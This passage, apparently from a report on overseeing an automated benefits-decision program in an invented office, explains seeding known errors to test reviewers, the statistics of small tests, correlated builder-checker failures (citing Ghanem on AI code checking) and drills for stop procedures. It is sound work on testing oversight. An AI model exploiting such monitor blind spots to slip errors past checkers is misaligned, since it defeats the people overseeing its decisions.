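To calculate a hit rate, evaluators need to know which decisions are wrong. If the program is 98% accurate, a monthly audit of 200 random decisions will find only about four wrong ones. Evaluators can get more by seeding errors, which means deliberately adding decisions they know are wrong.

In the invented office, an evaluator would take old claims that a panel had decided unanimously, change the names and dates, attach a wrong decision and put them in the caseworkers' queue. The evaluator would also add some disguised claims with the right decision, to measure false alarms. The software would have to intercept the decision letters for all these claims so that none reached anyone. The office would also have to keep the claims out of its files, because if a planted refusal got into the data for the next search, the search would reward programs for repeating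 it.

Estimates from small tests are very uncertain. If caseworkers find 12 of 20 seeded errors, the hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With a false alarm rate of exactly 10%, those limits correspond to *d*′ values of 0.9 and 2.2. The office could not say whether its caseworkers miss one error in five or nearly two in three. If they found 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. At 20 seeded errors a month, the office would need five months to test 100, and it might use five different programs in that time.

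Planting errors also makes errors more common. Adding 20 planted errors to a month's 500 claims raises the share of wrong decisions from 10% to 13.5%, or from 2% to 5.8% if the program makes only ten mistakes a month. Reviewers who see errors more often are probably more alert, so the test may overstate how many they normally catch. If they know that a missed error goes on their record, they may also start to override anything doubtful, and so catch more errors but also reverse more correct decisions. The office should tell staff that it runs such tests, and use the results to change the job before it blames anyone.

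The biggest doubt is whether seeded errors resemble the program's own. Ghanem gives a formula for this in the context of AI models that write and check software. Let *b* be the probability that the builder makes an error on a given case, and *t* the probability that the checker misses it. If the two make their mistakes independently once the case is given, the share of all cases in which an error escapes is

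*P* = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over cases. The covariance term is positive when the cases that are hard for the builder are also hard for the checker.

Suppose 80% of the invented office's claims are easy and 20% are hard. The program gets 5% of the easy claims and 30% of the hard ones wrong, or 10% overall. Caseworkers miss 20% of errors in easy claims and 80% in hard ones. If the evaluator spreads seeded errors evenly over all claims, caseworkers will miss 32% of them, and the office will expect caseworkers to miss 16 of the program's 50 monthly errors. They will actually miss 28, because most of the program's errors are in the hard claims.

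Ghanem measures the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. In the example, this ratio is 56% divided by 32%, or 1.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker fails independently of the builder.

Automated search gives a particular reason to expect a high value, because the search selected the program for matching past outcomes. If the caseworkers who now review the program also decided those past claims, it has probably picked up some of their mistakes, and they are unlikely to see anything wrong when it repeats them. The evaluator should therefore take some of the test errors from decisions that courts or outside panels have reversed, and compare the results with a panel's findings on the program's live decisions.

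### Tests for each control

Evaluators can plant errors in a draft of the evaluation function to test whether the invented office's officials notice them. They can test the office's board the same way if the board gets an accurate description of the faulty draft in plain language. To test a deployment limit, the office could run an unannounced drill in a copy of its system. The evaluator would feed in simulated claims that make the program refuse everyone, then measure how long it takes for the refusal letters to stop and how many would have gone out.

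A good result for one control is weak evidence that the others work. An excellent hit rate among caseworkers does not make up for an untested stop procedure, and a board that fully understands the objective may not know what happens to refusals. The table below is the author's synthesis of the criteria and tests discussed above, and no authority has adopted it.

| Control | Sign of nominal oversight | Test of meaningful oversight |
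|---|---|---|
| Objective | The board approves evaluation functions that none of its members can explain, and has never sent one back | Plant coding mistakes and omissions in a draft, count how many the board and its advisers find, and check that the function changes before the next search |
| Data | Officials sign a description of the data, and the people who run the search can consult the held-back claims whenever they like | Have a panel decide a random sample of old claims again without seeing the recorded outcomes, and check that the office corrects the errors and adds missing groups |
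| Program | Officials certify that they have read the code, or accept a machine-written summary of it | Give readers some programs with planted faults and some without, and count the faults they find and the false alarms they raise |
| Single case | Every decision carries a caseworker's name, and the override rate is the only evidence that this matters | Measure hits, false alarms and total mistakes with and without review, separately for refusals and payments |
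| Deployment limit | A cap or stop procedure exists in writing, but nobody has ever triggered it | Run an unannounced drill, and count the harmful decisions that would have taken effect before the program stopped |
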